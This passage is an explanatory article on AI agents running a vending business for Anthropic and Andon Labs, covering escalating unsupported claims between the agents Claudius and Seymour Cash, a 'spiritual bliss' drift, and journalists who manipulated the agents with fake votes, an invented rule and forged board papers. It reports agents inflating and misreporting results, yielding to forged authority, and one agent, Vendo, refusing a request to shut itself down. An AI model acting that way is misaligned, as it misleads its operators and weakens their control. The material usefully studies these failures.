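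Mentioning the manager afterwards could also mislead the people talking to Claudius. An employee who read that the job needed CEO approval might reasonably assume that a supervisor would have caught the mistake. The onion contract gives little support for that assumption, because the manager saw that proposal and wrote the terms itself.

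## Unsupported claims that the two agents repeated and enlarged

The manager approved the onion contract at an estimated price and put off getting exact quotes. In other exchanges, the agents made up a claim themselves and enlarged it as they talked. Three of these exchanges are public. The first two come from the deployment that Andon Labs does not name, where the chief executive was probably Seymour Cash. Anthropic published the third and names both agents.

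### Gym cards at $500 a month

A customer suggested that the shop stock gym membership cards. An operations agent told the chief executive that it was starting to research a partnership with Fitness SF, and that the idea "could generate $500+ monthly recurring with zero risk!" The chief executive replied enthusiastically. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0. Andon Labs published the exchange as one of the milder examples of how its agents talk to each other. The table covers each claim in the exchange.

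| Subject | Operations agent | What it had to go on | What the chief executive added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | A "breakthrough" | One customer's suggestion | "Customer-driven innovation at its finest" |
| Progress | "Executing immediately" | The research was only starting | Execution is "confirmed" |
| Income | Could be $500 or more a month | No price, discount or contact at the gym | Drops "could" and calls the sum an "empire transformation" |
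| Risk | Zero | No terms from the gym | Repeats it |
| Timing | A proposal within two hours | Its own promise | The promise shows "systematic excellence" |
| Other services | Nothing | Nothing | The model "scales across multiple premium services" |

According to its to-do list, the operations agent still had to find out who handled corporate memberships at the gym, what day passes cost in bulk, and whether a company discount existed. It could not estimate a profit without a purchase price, and it did not specify whether the $500 was profit or sales. Under the manager's 50% margin rule, $500 of sales would leave the shop $250, and a $500 profit would require $1,000 of sales. If the shop made $5 on each day pass, it would have to sell 100 passes a month to make a $500 profit.

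The claim of zero risk has slightly more support, because the list also mentioned a "customer-funded" arrangement. This may mean that customers would pay before the shop bought anything, which would protect the shop from unsold cards. But the shop would still owe refunds if the gym turned customers away, and the gym might not allow anyone to resell its passes.

The operations agent wrote "could", but the chief executive dropped the word, and a guess became a figure that two agents agreed on. The chief executive asked no questions to check it, such as how many people had said they would buy a card. Even if the figure had been right, it would have been far from a transformation, because Seymour Cash's target of $15,000 for the quarter works out at $5,000 a month, ten times as much. The chief executive also proposed extending the model to other services before the shop had sold any cards, much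 as Seymour Cash had wanted to reuse the onion contract for other bulk orders.

Andon Labs trimmed its published conversations, so an earlier message may have given a reason for the $500, though the list of things still to find out makes this unlikely. Andon Labs does not report whether the proposal arrived within two hours or whether the shop ever sold a gym card. The manager clearly amplified the claim, but there is no sign that the shop lost money as a result.

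### A half-hour delay in paying refunds

The second case involved only the chief executive, which was waiting for Andon Labs' staff to pay customers' refunds. Its private reasoning, time-stamped 7:09 p.m., included two plausible claims, that task number 442 was blocked and that more than 30 minutes had passed without an answer. The agent concluded from these that the silence was permanent, that operations could not continue, and that nothing remained of the foundation of the "empire".

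None of these conclusions followed. A customer would still get the refund if it arrived an hour late, and the shop could presumably keep selling snacks in the meantime. If the clock showed local time, the staff may have been at dinner.

The agent's reasoning repeats the same few points in increasingly strong words. It first describes the task as blocked and ends by describing the whole payment system as "annihilated", without mentioning any new information in between. Andon Labs describes this as one of many similar traces from the episode. The agent also created many notes and tasks in the same style, which Andon Labs calls "practically meaningless".

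The notes may have made things worse, because an agent that later reads its own note about an annihilated payment system cannot easily tell that the note reflects a mood and not a finding. Andon Labs reports that the exaggerated style seems to grow over time as models interact with themselves and with other models, but it does not describe an agent being misled by its own notes.

The agent could have responded usefully by sending the staff one message with the names and amounts, telling the customers that a person had to approve their refunds, and checking again later. In phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for setting reminders, which suits this kind of wait, but nobody has reported whether the manager had one too.

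A single agent can also get into this state. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Latent Space about an early run of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 decided to stop trading. The simulation offered no way to close the business and kept charging a daily fee of $2, which the model reported to the FBI as cybercrime. Nobody had programmed a reply from the FBI, and the model's messages became more existential and began to use capitals. An interviewer suggested that repetition was partly to blame, since the model kept trying to quit and kept seeing the same charge. Petersson's co-founder, Axel Backlund, said that models of that time broke down when their context windows were very full.

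In both episodes, an agent waited for someone who did not reply, and each new check returned the same bad result. The payment crisis is therefore poor evidence that having two agents causes escalation. But it is evidence against relying on a manager to stop escalation, because the agent in charge was the one that overreacted. Andon Labs does not mention any operations agent that tried to calm it down.

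### Four continents and an infinite pipeline

Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been chatting all night. Anthropic has published only one of these exchanges, in which Seymour Cash announced "eternal transcendence" in capital letters and summed up the achievement as "12 hours 47 minutes: $0 → $527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents!"

Some of this may be true. If the $527 was revenue, the shop had a very good day, taking in more than two and a half times the daily target of about $197 implied by another of the manager's messages. Anthropic does not confirm the figure or explain what the agents were timing.

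The rest is wrong or has no clear meaning. In sales, a pipeline is the set of orders a business hopes to close, so it cannot be infinite. The shop had locations in San Francisco, New York and London, which are on two continents. It may not have had all three at the time, since Anthropic opened the New York and London locations during phase two and does not date the exchange. Seymour Cash might have been counting the home countries of suppliers or customers, but neither agent explained the number, and Claudius did not ask about it.

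In this case Claudius, the subordinate, enlarged the manager's claims. It called the message "the absolute pinnacle of achievement" and turned it into a list of "ultimate completion metrics". The duration and the money came from Seymour Cash. Under geography, Claudius wrote that the business had gone from local to "4 continents transcendent", turning a loose remark about a pipeline into a description of where the shop operated. It added that 27 notes documented the journey. If those notes existed, the agents had spent part of the night writing to themselves about it, as Seymour Cash did during the payment crisis.

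Claudius also called its reply the "ultimate final" response, after Seymour Cash had already declared an ultimate final achievement. Both agents kept announcing the end of the conversation but continued to reply. A human employee can leave a message like Seymour Cash's unanswered, but an agent that runs whenever a message arrives will usually reply, which triggers the other agent again. Anthropic has not described its agent channel in enough detail to show whether either agent had a way to stop.

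These nights were common enough to stand out in an analysis that Andon Labs once ran on all the agents' traces, according to Petersson. The analysis used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then grouped messages with similar numbers, and a language model labeled each group. One group got labels such as "religious", "existential" and "transcendence". Petersson recalled that it consisted largely of messages like the ones from these nights, full of glitter emojis.

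The analysis shows that the overnight talk was distinct from the shop's ordinary messages and that there was enough of it to form a group. It does not show how much there was, because Petersson, who described the analysis from memory, did not give the group's size or the number of other groups. A language model wrote the group's label, which describes the vocabulary of the messages and does not establish what the agents believed.

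### The same drift in conversations without a shop

Anthropic had seen something similar in the laboratory. In a footnote to its account of the overnight chats, it refers readers to the system card for Claude 4, the report on testing that it published with those models in 2025. In one test described there, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them little except that they were free to do as they liked.

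In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the two copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emojis or silence. Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. On average, "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation and "eternal" about 54 times. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of the conversations and "perfect" in all of them. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

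Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a process tends to settle into from many different starting points. Anthropic reports that the state emerged without training intended to produce it.

Unlike these pairs, the shop's agents had a job to do, but that offers only partial protection against entering the state. In separate automated tests where Opus 4 had a specific task or role, it still entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One of these interactions began with the model planning a criminal network for an auditor that was trying to draw out dangerous behavior, and ended in lines about a "gateless gate". The shop's agents also had time for many more than 50 turns if they kept writing to each other for nearly 13 hours.

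As far as anyone has reported, the shop never ran on Opus 4, so a later test that included Sonnet 4, which the shop used early in phase two, is a closer match. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic ran 200 open-ended conversations for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations. Anthropic says earlier models often ended in long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis. The exchange between Claudius and Seymour Cash is closer to that description than to Sanskrit and silence.

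The agents in the shop added business vocabulary. Opus 4 celebrated consciousness in its conversations, while Seymour Cash and Claudius celebrated revenue, documentation and geographic reach. The shop's version is more of a problem for a company because "4 continents", unlike "all becomes one", can be mistaken for a sales report.

It is less clear whether changing the model alone would have stopped the overnight talk. According to the Mythos Preview card, the celebratory ending disappears from the 4.5 generation onward, which would include Sonnet 4.5, the shop's later model. However, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five 60-message conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.5 and found that they still reached spiritual and symbolic language within the first half. The two results may not conflict, because Anthropic counted a specific kind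 of ending, while the later study used different prompts and a broader category, to which a language model assigned each conversation. Anthropic credits firmer prompting with stopping the overnight talk in the shop.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that drift of some kind is normal when a model talks to a copy of itself. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The debates began similarly across models, then diverged until each model's debates had their own style. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones.

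One proposed explanation for the bliss state is that each copy may reflect back a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and the small increases compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each message is 10% more intense than the one before, a step that doesn't look unreasonable to the agent taking it. The intensity roughly doubles after seven messages and reaches about 17 times its starting level after 30.

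One of Anthropic's results with Opus 4 fits this account well. When the two copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual talk began. The account fits the payment crisis less well, because there a single agent amplified alarm instead of warmth, so it explains at most part of what went wrong in the shop. Ko and Geiping say the phenomenon is poorly understood.

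### Inflated language, false beliefs and harmful actions

The most ordinary error in the manager's published messages is a wrong figure in the message about the third quarter. Seymour Cash put the gap between revenue and the target at $12,287.25. Revenue was $2,649.20 and the target was $15,000, so the gap was actually $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more. The same message correctly puts revenue at 17.7% of the target.

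An out-of-date revenue figure doesn't explain the error very well. Revenue normally grows during a quarter, so an old gap should be too large, and this one is too small. The gap would be correct if revenue stood at $2,712.75, perhaps before the shop deducted some refunds. Or the manager may have subtracted incorrectly, as language models sometimes do without a calculator. An error of half a percent would hardly change any decision, but it shows that the agent responsible for the shop's finances could send out a wrong total without checking it. Anthropic does not report that Claudius noticed.

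The phrase "eternal transcendence" looks much worse than this but may matter less. It is unclear what would make it true or false, so it is hard to say that either agent believed it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use a practical definition of belief, in which a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer explains and predicts what it does. By that definition, there is little evidence that Seymour Cash believed the shop was on four continents, since no source describes it trying to restock a machine in a city where the shop had none.

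The chief executive in the payment crisis came closer to holding a false belief. It called the refund system permanently blocked, then wrote many notes and tasks that make some sense only if there was an emergency. The $500 from gym cards is harder to classify. Neither agent is known to have acted on it, but businesses do act on claims of this kind. Over a quarter it would come to $1,500, about 12% of the gap that Seymour Cash still had to close. A manager that counted on this money might have approved a bulk purchase of passes or paid less attention to refunds. The gym card exchange sounds the least alarming of the three, but its claim is the most likely to mislead someone who reads it later.

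Andon Labs looked for harmful actions that matched the agents' language and found none. The chief executive wrote about an "empire" and sometimes used the word "nuclear", but no agent tried to take power in a way that matched these words. The agents tried to win customers and enter new markets, as Andon Labs expected of anything running a business. It saw no agent collect sensitive information from customers, refuse maintenance or resist being shut down.

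Andon Labs also describes the power relations between the agents as "surprisingly stable", so the chief executive's language did not start a power struggle. This stability is good for safety but more mixed for correcting errors, since a subordinate that never challenges its manager will not challenge a claim about four continents either.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues found some further evidence that spiritual language may not lead to dangerous conduct. After models had talked to copies of themselves, the researchers gave them 300 harmful requests on subjects such as chemistry and biology, with the earlier conversation still in the context. Sonnet 4.5 gave safe answers nearly every time, as it had before, and the models with room to improve gave safe answers more often. The researchers don't credit the spiritual content for this, because a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on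 one model. Refusing harmful requests is also a very different skill from running a shop, so the result doesn't show whether a long night of mutual praise would make an agent more generous with store credit.

The harm Andon Labs observed was more mundane. In extreme cases, the agents acted with such urgency that they stopped using their tools efficiently. Andon Labs also warns that the style raises the risk of serious misunderstandings. A human who receives dozens of apocalyptic tasks may miss the one that contains a customer's refund. The overnight conversations also cost money, because the companies pay for every message a model writes. Backlund complained to Latent Space about waking up to find that the agents had spent the night "burning tokens", the units of text in which model use is measured. Customers saw less of this than the staff did, because the agents consistently wrote more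 briefly and professionally to customers than to each other.

No source gives rates of confabulation with and without the manager. Claudius invented a Venmo account and a colleague called Sarah when it worked alone, so the manager did not introduce the problem. Finding out whether the manager made it better or worse would require checking a sample of messages from each period against the shop's records and counting the false claims. The total number of false claims could have risen even if each message was as reliable as before, because the two agents could now write to each other through the night.

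Andon Labs could not have gotten this count from its routine monitoring. The company had other AI agents watch for misbehavior in real time, but to save money it showed them only a short stretch of messages at a time, and it acknowledges that these monitors often could not tell whether an agent's statements were true. It also had a reasoning model review longer stretches of the history afterwards, but it has not published error rates from those reviews.

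## False claims about who was in charge: the naming vote and the forged board papers

Customers also made false claims to the agents, and some of the most successful were about who was in charge of the shop. Before the AI manager started, Anthropic employees got Claudius to declare a human colleague chief executive. A Wall Street Journal reporter later forged board papers suspending the manager, Seymour Cash, and the manager gave in.

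### The vote for a name

Andon Labs wanted a name for its new chief executive agent and asked Claudius to hold an election. Lukas Petersson told Latent Space that one employee proposed "Jimmy Apples" and convinced Claudius that Apple's Tim Cook had pledged the votes of all Apple employees. Claudius counted 164,000 votes for the name and called this revolutionary for democracy.

Claudius could have seen the problem without contacting Apple. One employee had claimed about 300 times as many votes as Andon Labs had customers. By Andon Labs' own count, all seven of its machines together had a little over 500 users in late August 2025.

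Anthropic describes another claim of a bloc vote. An employee named Mihir proposed the name "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for it. Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had won the election and was now the actual chief executive of the business.

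Neither account explains what happened to the 164,000 votes for Jimmy Apples. No department at Anthropic could have outvoted them, so Claudius must have discarded them, forgotten them or decided that votes for a name did not count in an election for a person. Petersson recalled that the thread had hundreds of messages and that Claudius was very confused, so it may have lost count.

Axel Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the Apple trick worked within about two messages, although Claude was usually good at resisting such short attempts. He said that when a customer built up a story over ten messages or more, Claude always came to believe it.

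Claudius had no manager to consult during the vote, so Seymour Cash had no part in the error. The error was more serious than choosing a silly name, because Claudius gave a customer the post whose holder would later have to approve all the shop's financial decisions.

### How the human chief executive left office

Petersson and Anthropic give different accounts of the vote. In Petersson's account, the winner, whom he did not name, told Claudius that the vote was really about who should be chief executive and that he was the best candidate. The winner then got his friends to vote for him, and he resigned the next day. In Anthropic's account, the colleague had only proposed a change of name, and Claudius seems to have confused naming a chief executive with choosing one. The people overseeing the project then had to "wrest control back" and give it to Seymour Cash, whom they had already chosen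 for the job.

The endings of the two accounts are compatible if the winner stepped down, perhaps at the overseers' request, and the overseers then installed Seymour Cash. Petersson said he did not remember how Seymour Cash came about, so his account does not rule this out. The two beginnings could also both be true, since one person may have suggested the new name while another argued that the vote was about the post. If the accounts do conflict, Anthropic's is probably more reliable, because it appeared about six months before Petersson's interview and Petersson was recounting one of the project's funniest moments from memory.

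In both versions, people ended the mix-up, and Claudius did not notice its mistake. Neither version mentions any order the human chief executive gave while in office, so the episode probably did not harm the shop.

A false identity came closer to costing money at another, unnamed Andon Labs deployment. Customers created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and convinced the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. According to Andon Labs, no order went through because a human still had to complete every purchase. The software showed that agent only the names of Slack users, so it had no easy way to tell the two profiles apart, whereas Claudius had enough information to doubt that Apple's staff had voted.

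### A week at the Wall Street Journal without a manager

Anthropic brought in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom because its own employees were trying less often to trick the shop. Anthropic had added no new safeguards against manipulation for phase two, so even the second setup had no filter designed to catch people like the journalists.

Joanna Stern, the journalist who ran the trial, agreed to it in mid-November. It lasted three weeks. The machine was a cabinet with a large fridge bolted to the side and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so the shop relied on customers' honesty, and Claudius had only the information people entered into the system. Stern received the deliveries, stocked the shelves, logged the contents and put up a security camera. Claudius started with $1,000.

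The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 without a manager. Claudius was strict while only a few people could write to it. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", explained that selling cigarettes requires a special licence, and raised concerns about selling underwear in an office. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius eventually announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", when everything in the machine would be free for two hours on a Monday.

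Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, made the giveaway open-ended. He told Claudius that it had broken a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Barry had made up the rule, but Claudius cut every price to zero. Like the Apple votes, this was a claim about authority that Claudius could have questioned. Making everything free would also have been an odd response to a privacy breach, even if the rule had been real.

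Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a live betta fish, bottles of wine and, supposedly for marketing, the PlayStation it had previously ruled out. It gave all of them away. It also told one of Stern's colleagues that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found the colleague looking for it.

Stern had to approve each order that week, in the first version, but this check did not stop any of these purchases. She presumably let the PlayStation through. That made sense for a journalist who wanted to see what Claudius would do, but a shop owner who cared about the money would have lost less.

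According to Stern, Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of the first version, although her headline mentions only hundreds of dollars. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may explain the difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* presents the $1,000 as the loss over all three weeks, but in Stern's account Claudius was already that far in the red before the manager arrived.

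### The same newsroom with Seymour Cash in charge

After about a week, the newsroom moved to the second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash managing Claudius. In the two agents' private channel, which Stern could read, Seymour Cash wrote that it had stopped the free promotion and now had to wait for sales to come in. For a while, Claudius again turned down price cuts and special orders.

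The manager ended the giveaway, which customers had every reason to defend. This is the clearest published case of the manager curbing an expensive error.

The manager may not have caused Claudius's stricter behavior afterwards, because the newsroom got a new model at the same time. The table compares the two versions.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4.5 |
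| Manager | None | Seymour Cash |
| Purchases | Stern approved each one | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 alone |
| Early behavior | Refused a PlayStation, cigarettes and underwear | Refused price cuts and special orders |
| How journalists won | Soviet role-play and a fake company rule | Forged company and board papers |
| Prices afterwards | Zero | Zero |

The newsroom did not test Sonnet 4.5 without a manager or Sonnet 3.7 with one, and Claudius might have refused the price cuts in either setup. Claudius had also been strict at the start of the first version, when it had no manager, so a good start is weak evidence of what the manager added. But the second start was probably harder, because by then the journalists had practice at tricking Claudius and were used to free snacks.

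The new purchasing rule reduced human control. The limit applied to each order, so twelve $80 orders would have cost $960, nearly as much as the shop's starting balance. The rule also did nothing to stop Claudius from giving away goods it already had. Stern does not report the shop's takings during the stricter period or how long it lasted, so it is unclear whether the shop made money under Seymour Cash.

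### The forged board papers

Long returned with a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a Delaware public-benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. Long also forged notes of a board meeting that named people in the Slack channel as board members. Stern thought the document looked very official but was obviously AI-generated.

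According to these notes, the board had suspended the power of the manager, Seymour Cash, to approve decisions and had temporarily stopped all for-profit vending. Long probably needed both measures, because if the board had only suspended Seymour Cash, Claudius would have had nobody to approve a giveaway and might have left prices unchanged. The suspension of for-profit vending gave Claudius an instruction to follow.

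The forgery also got around the manager's instructions to put profit first. Those instructions might help an agent turn down a bad offer, but they were no help in judging Long's claim that Seymour Cash no longer had the right to decide.

Claudius reacted well at first. It told Seymour Cash that Long had posted what appeared to be fabricated notes, listed their main claims and called them an apparent fraud attempt "to usurp your authority as CEO". The manager told Claudius not to accept any orders based on the notes. Long would have to get Rob, Ashley, Caitlin or Joanna to confirm the meeting on the record. If she could not, Claudius should publicly call the notes fabricated. The manager said its own authority would stand "until proven otherwise".

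These messages show that both agents doubted the forged resolution, although The Decoder writes that they accepted it without question. According to Stern, the manager then went into a tailspin, talked things through with Claudius and accepted the board coup. Seymour Cash had curbed the first giveaway but approved this one, and everything in the shop was free again.

Stern's article does not include the messages in which the manager changed its mind, so the reason is uncertain. One of the four colleagues may have played along and confirmed the meeting, in which case the manager followed its own test, but the test was bad. Or nobody may have confirmed it, and the manager dropped the test. The second explanation fits Stern's account better, because she mentions no confirmation and describes a tailspin. It is also unclear which agent gave in first, or whether Seymour Cash read the papers or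 relied on Claudius's summary.

Even after accepting the papers, the agents could have suspended for-profit vending by selling the stock at cost or closing until the board met again. Instead they gave everything away, which was more expensive. Stern gives no separate figure for this second giveaway, but she describes the business as bankrupt by the end of the trial.

A few months earlier, Petersson had told The Cognitive Revolution that a model will know something is illegal when asked directly, but will not realise this when someone tricks it into doing the same thing. The newsroom case is more troubling because Claudius recognised the fraud while Long was attempting it and still ended up complying. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that its context window had filled up.

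Logan Graham of Anthropic also told Stern that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude, which may therefore be harder to fool than the one Long tricked. Graham still saw the trial as progress and said that earlier models would have done far worse.

### Whom the manager could have asked

The manager's demand for confirmation would have given the shop little protection, because only one of the four people named had to say yes, and all four could expect free snacks if they did. Rob was presumably Barry, who had invented the company rule, and Joanna was presumably Stern, who was running the test. Ashley and Caitlin were probably colleagues too.

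If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of playing along, Long would have found at least one accomplice about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If the manager had required all four to confirm, Long would have succeeded only about 6% of the time. But even this stricter test would have been weak, because four colleagues in a newsroom can agree on a story in advance.

Seymour Cash may also have taken the four names from the forged notes. It sought confirmation from an "actual board member", and the notes identified people in the Slack channel as board members. If it did take the names from them, it was already treating the invented board as real and questioned only whether the board had met.

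The agents needed to check with someone outside the conversation, and Stern does not report that they did. Andon Labs had set up the shop, so its staff could have told the agents that the business had no such board. The agent behind the $1 Happy Hour asked Andon Labs for guidance, but it is unclear whether the newsroom's agents had a similar way to ask. Claudius could at least search the web, and anyone can look up a company by name in Delaware's online register.

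An outside check works only if the customer cannot control the answer. If the manager had written to an address printed in the forged papers, Long could have replied herself. A Slack message under an Andon Labs employee's name would not have been enough either, as the $5 MacBook incident had shown. The agents would have needed a channel to their operators that customers could not use.

They may also have found a newly discovered board less odd than a human shopkeeper would. One of Andon Labs' agents had already created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

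### A forged letter for Vendo

Fortune's journalists tried a similar trick on a later Andon Labs agent called Vendo, before the magazine's June 2026 conference for chief operating officers in Arizona. About 25 editors and reporters took part, and Vendo was supposed to obtain essential items for attendees. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026) describes Andon Labs' technology as powered by Claude but does not name a version.

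One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead. The letter mentioned senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana.

Vendo did better than Seymour Cash, but it faced a different test. Lichtenberg does not say what the letter's sender requested. Petersson said he was relieved and spoke of how easy it might be to get illegal goods from AIs, so the sender may have asked for something illegal. If so, Vendo could have refused because of the goods, without recognising the forgery. Long asked for nothing more dangerous than free snacks in her papers. She had also spent more than 140 messages on her Soviet story, while Lichtenberg mentions only one letter. Backlund had found that Claude resisted short attempts much better than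 long ones.

The refusal also doesn't show that an AI manager had improved. Lichtenberg writes that Andon Labs' stores and cafes each have a lead agent acting as chief executive over other agents, but does not mention a manager reviewing Vendo's decision. Vendo may have run on a newer model than the newsroom's agents, which alone could explain the better result.

A Fortune employee also asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and Vendo refused. Refusing was correct if the employee had no authority over Vendo, for the same reason that Seymour Cash should have ignored the board papers, but refusing the same request from Andon Labs would have been a serious safety problem. Lichtenberg does not report that Vendo checked whether the employee had authority. An agent that refused every such request would be hard to fool with forged papers, but its owners couldn't stop it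 by asking.

Vendo made its worst mistakes when dozens of requests arrived at once, not when customers deceived it. It lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it had not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said the agent is very good at a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" when people ask for a hundred things in parallel.

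## Changes that did improve the shop: procedures, human reminders, separate jobs and newer models

Journalists kept finding ways to break Andon Labs' agents, but the original shop at Anthropic had started to make money. In Anthropic's chart of the combined profits of all its locations, weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared as phase two went on. In Learning Library's transcript of the company's video, a speaker says the business made "a modest amount of money" over the second part of the experiment. The AI manager, Seymour Cash, was in place for much of this time, but the recovery is easier to connect to several other changes in the shop.

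### When the profits began

In late August 2025, Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help. The Decoder dates the steady weekly profits at Anthropic to October. Lukas Petersson recalled a similar timeline, telling Lichtenberg that six months after the shop opened, it was doing so well that "it started to become a bit boring".

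The manager probably started in the summer, weeks or months before the steady profits began. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, just before the profits, so the timing makes the new model a more likely cause than the manager. This evidence is weak because Andon Labs was writing about all of its machines and may have meant total profit since opening, which the early losses would have pulled down even after several good weeks.

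Anthropic gives no dollar total for the profit and does not list the costs it subtracted. Andon Labs charged its agents a fee for restocking and other physical work, and every message the agents wrote also cost money. If the chart leaves out the cost of running the models, it makes the manager in particular look more worthwhile than it was, because a second agent that reads and writes messages all day adds to that cost whether or not it catches any errors.

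### Checking the price before quoting it

Anthropic counts a new procedure for handling product requests among its most effective changes. In phase one, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, it was prompted to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

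Guessing prices can lose money even when the guesses are right on average. Suppose an item costs the shop $50 and customers can buy it elsewhere for $60. Claudius quotes $40 to half of them and $80 to the other half. The average quote is $60, which is above cost, but customers accept only the $40 quotes, so the shop loses $10 on every sale. If Claudius checks the cost first, it has no reason to quote $40.

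Realistic delivery dates save the shop money because a customer who expects a parcel in two days and waits ten may ask for a refund or store credit. Seymour Cash approved most requests for leniency.

The new procedure depended on better tools, which Anthropic added during the same phase.

| Addition | What Claudius could now do | Loss it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase costs in the inventory system | Always see what the shop had paid for an item | Selling stock below cost |
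| Web browser | Compare suppliers' prices and delivery terms | Overpaying, or quoting from a guess |
| Payment links | Collect the money before ordering | Special orders that nobody pays for |
| Customer records | Track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders | Forgotten orders and the refunds that follow |
| Reminders | Come back to a task later | Missed follow-ups |

One simple change in phase two was to show Claudius the purchase cost whenever it used the inventory system. The note-taking tool that Anthropic gave it in phase one helped only if Claudius wrote the right things down and looked them up again.

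Payment links matter most for custom goods, which the shop cannot easily sell to anyone else. If a custom mug costs $6 and sells for $12, one unpaid order cancels out the profit from one paid order. If it sells for $7.50, the shop makes only $1.50 per sale, and one unpaid order cancels out the profit from four paid ones. Collecting the money first is therefore more important when margins are thin.

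Anthropic concludes that "bureaucracy matters" and compares procedures and checklists to an institutional memory that saves employees from common mistakes. The price check gave Claudius a supplier's price, which a customer could not change by telling a sad story. The manager's approval rule was also bureaucracy, but it added only the opinion of another agent, Seymour Cash, who usually heard the customer's story from Claudius.

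The procedure and tools still had limits, since an agent can see that a mug cost $6 and still give it away. When Anthropic described the shop's expansion to New York and London, it also admitted that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

### Newer models, firmer prompts and bored customers

The effect of a better model is easier to see in a simulation than in the shop. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a newer version of the simulated vending business, scores each model by the money it has in the bank after a year. Axel Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs deliberately uses one simple setup for every model, without elaborate teams of agents. Differences in score therefore mostly reflect differences between the models.

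Newer models can do much better in the simulation. As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs, 61% more than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by only about $245, well within the margins of error. The simulation also leaves out the office workers who caused many of the shop's losses. Backlund called real people "out of distribution", meaning they behave unlike anything in the simulation.

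Andon Labs credits better models with the shop's recovery. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), by a Japanese technology writer, summarises a September 2026 company post about Pion, Andon Labs' platform for AI-run businesses. According to this summary, the shop became profitable as the models improved, and by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit.

Better models have not made all of Andon Labs' businesses profitable. In April 2026, the company put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a San Francisco store. Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left about five months later, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), quoting an SFGate reporter. The store has to pay rent and wages, while the fridge at Anthropic stood in a client's lunchroom with many curious customers in the building.

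Besides the firmer prompts, Anthropic credits employees' growing bored of pressing for deals, which it says happened largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Their boredom alone could have greatly reduced losses, even if the agents hadn't improved. If Claudius keeps giving in to one in five requests for a bargain, and employees go from 50 such requests a week to 10, the number of bad deals falls from ten to two. That is an 80% drop, the same as the fall in discounts that Anthropic reports after the manager arrived.

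The Wall Street Journal trial suggests that the customers' boredom mattered. The newsroom's second setup also had Sonnet 4.5 and a manager, but the shop went bankrupt with customers who were new to the game and determined to win.

### Why the manager's share is unknown

Because so many changes were made at once, the profit record shows only their combined effect. Suppose the shop's weekly profit rose by $80. The manager could have cost the shop $20 a week while the other changes added $100, or earned it $20 a week while they added $60. Anthropic's profit chart would look the same in both cases.

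The changes also affected one another, so even a complete list of their dates would not fully separate their effects. Higher prices may have led more customers to plead for exceptions, giving the manager, Seymour Cash, more chances to approve them. A better model would have improved both the manager and Claudius.

Anthropic could have learned more by having the manager oversee San Francisco but not New York for a few months, with the same model, prompts and tools in both cities. The comparison would have been imperfect, since only the San Francisco staff had spent months trying tricks on the shopkeeper, and their best ones no longer worked as well. Using the manager only in alternate weeks would have kept the customers the same, but they would soon have learned to save their requests for the weeks without it.

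Anthropic thought the shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager, and said that pressure from above "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance". It concluded that the chief executive of a business like this has to be well calibrated, not that the business has no use for one.

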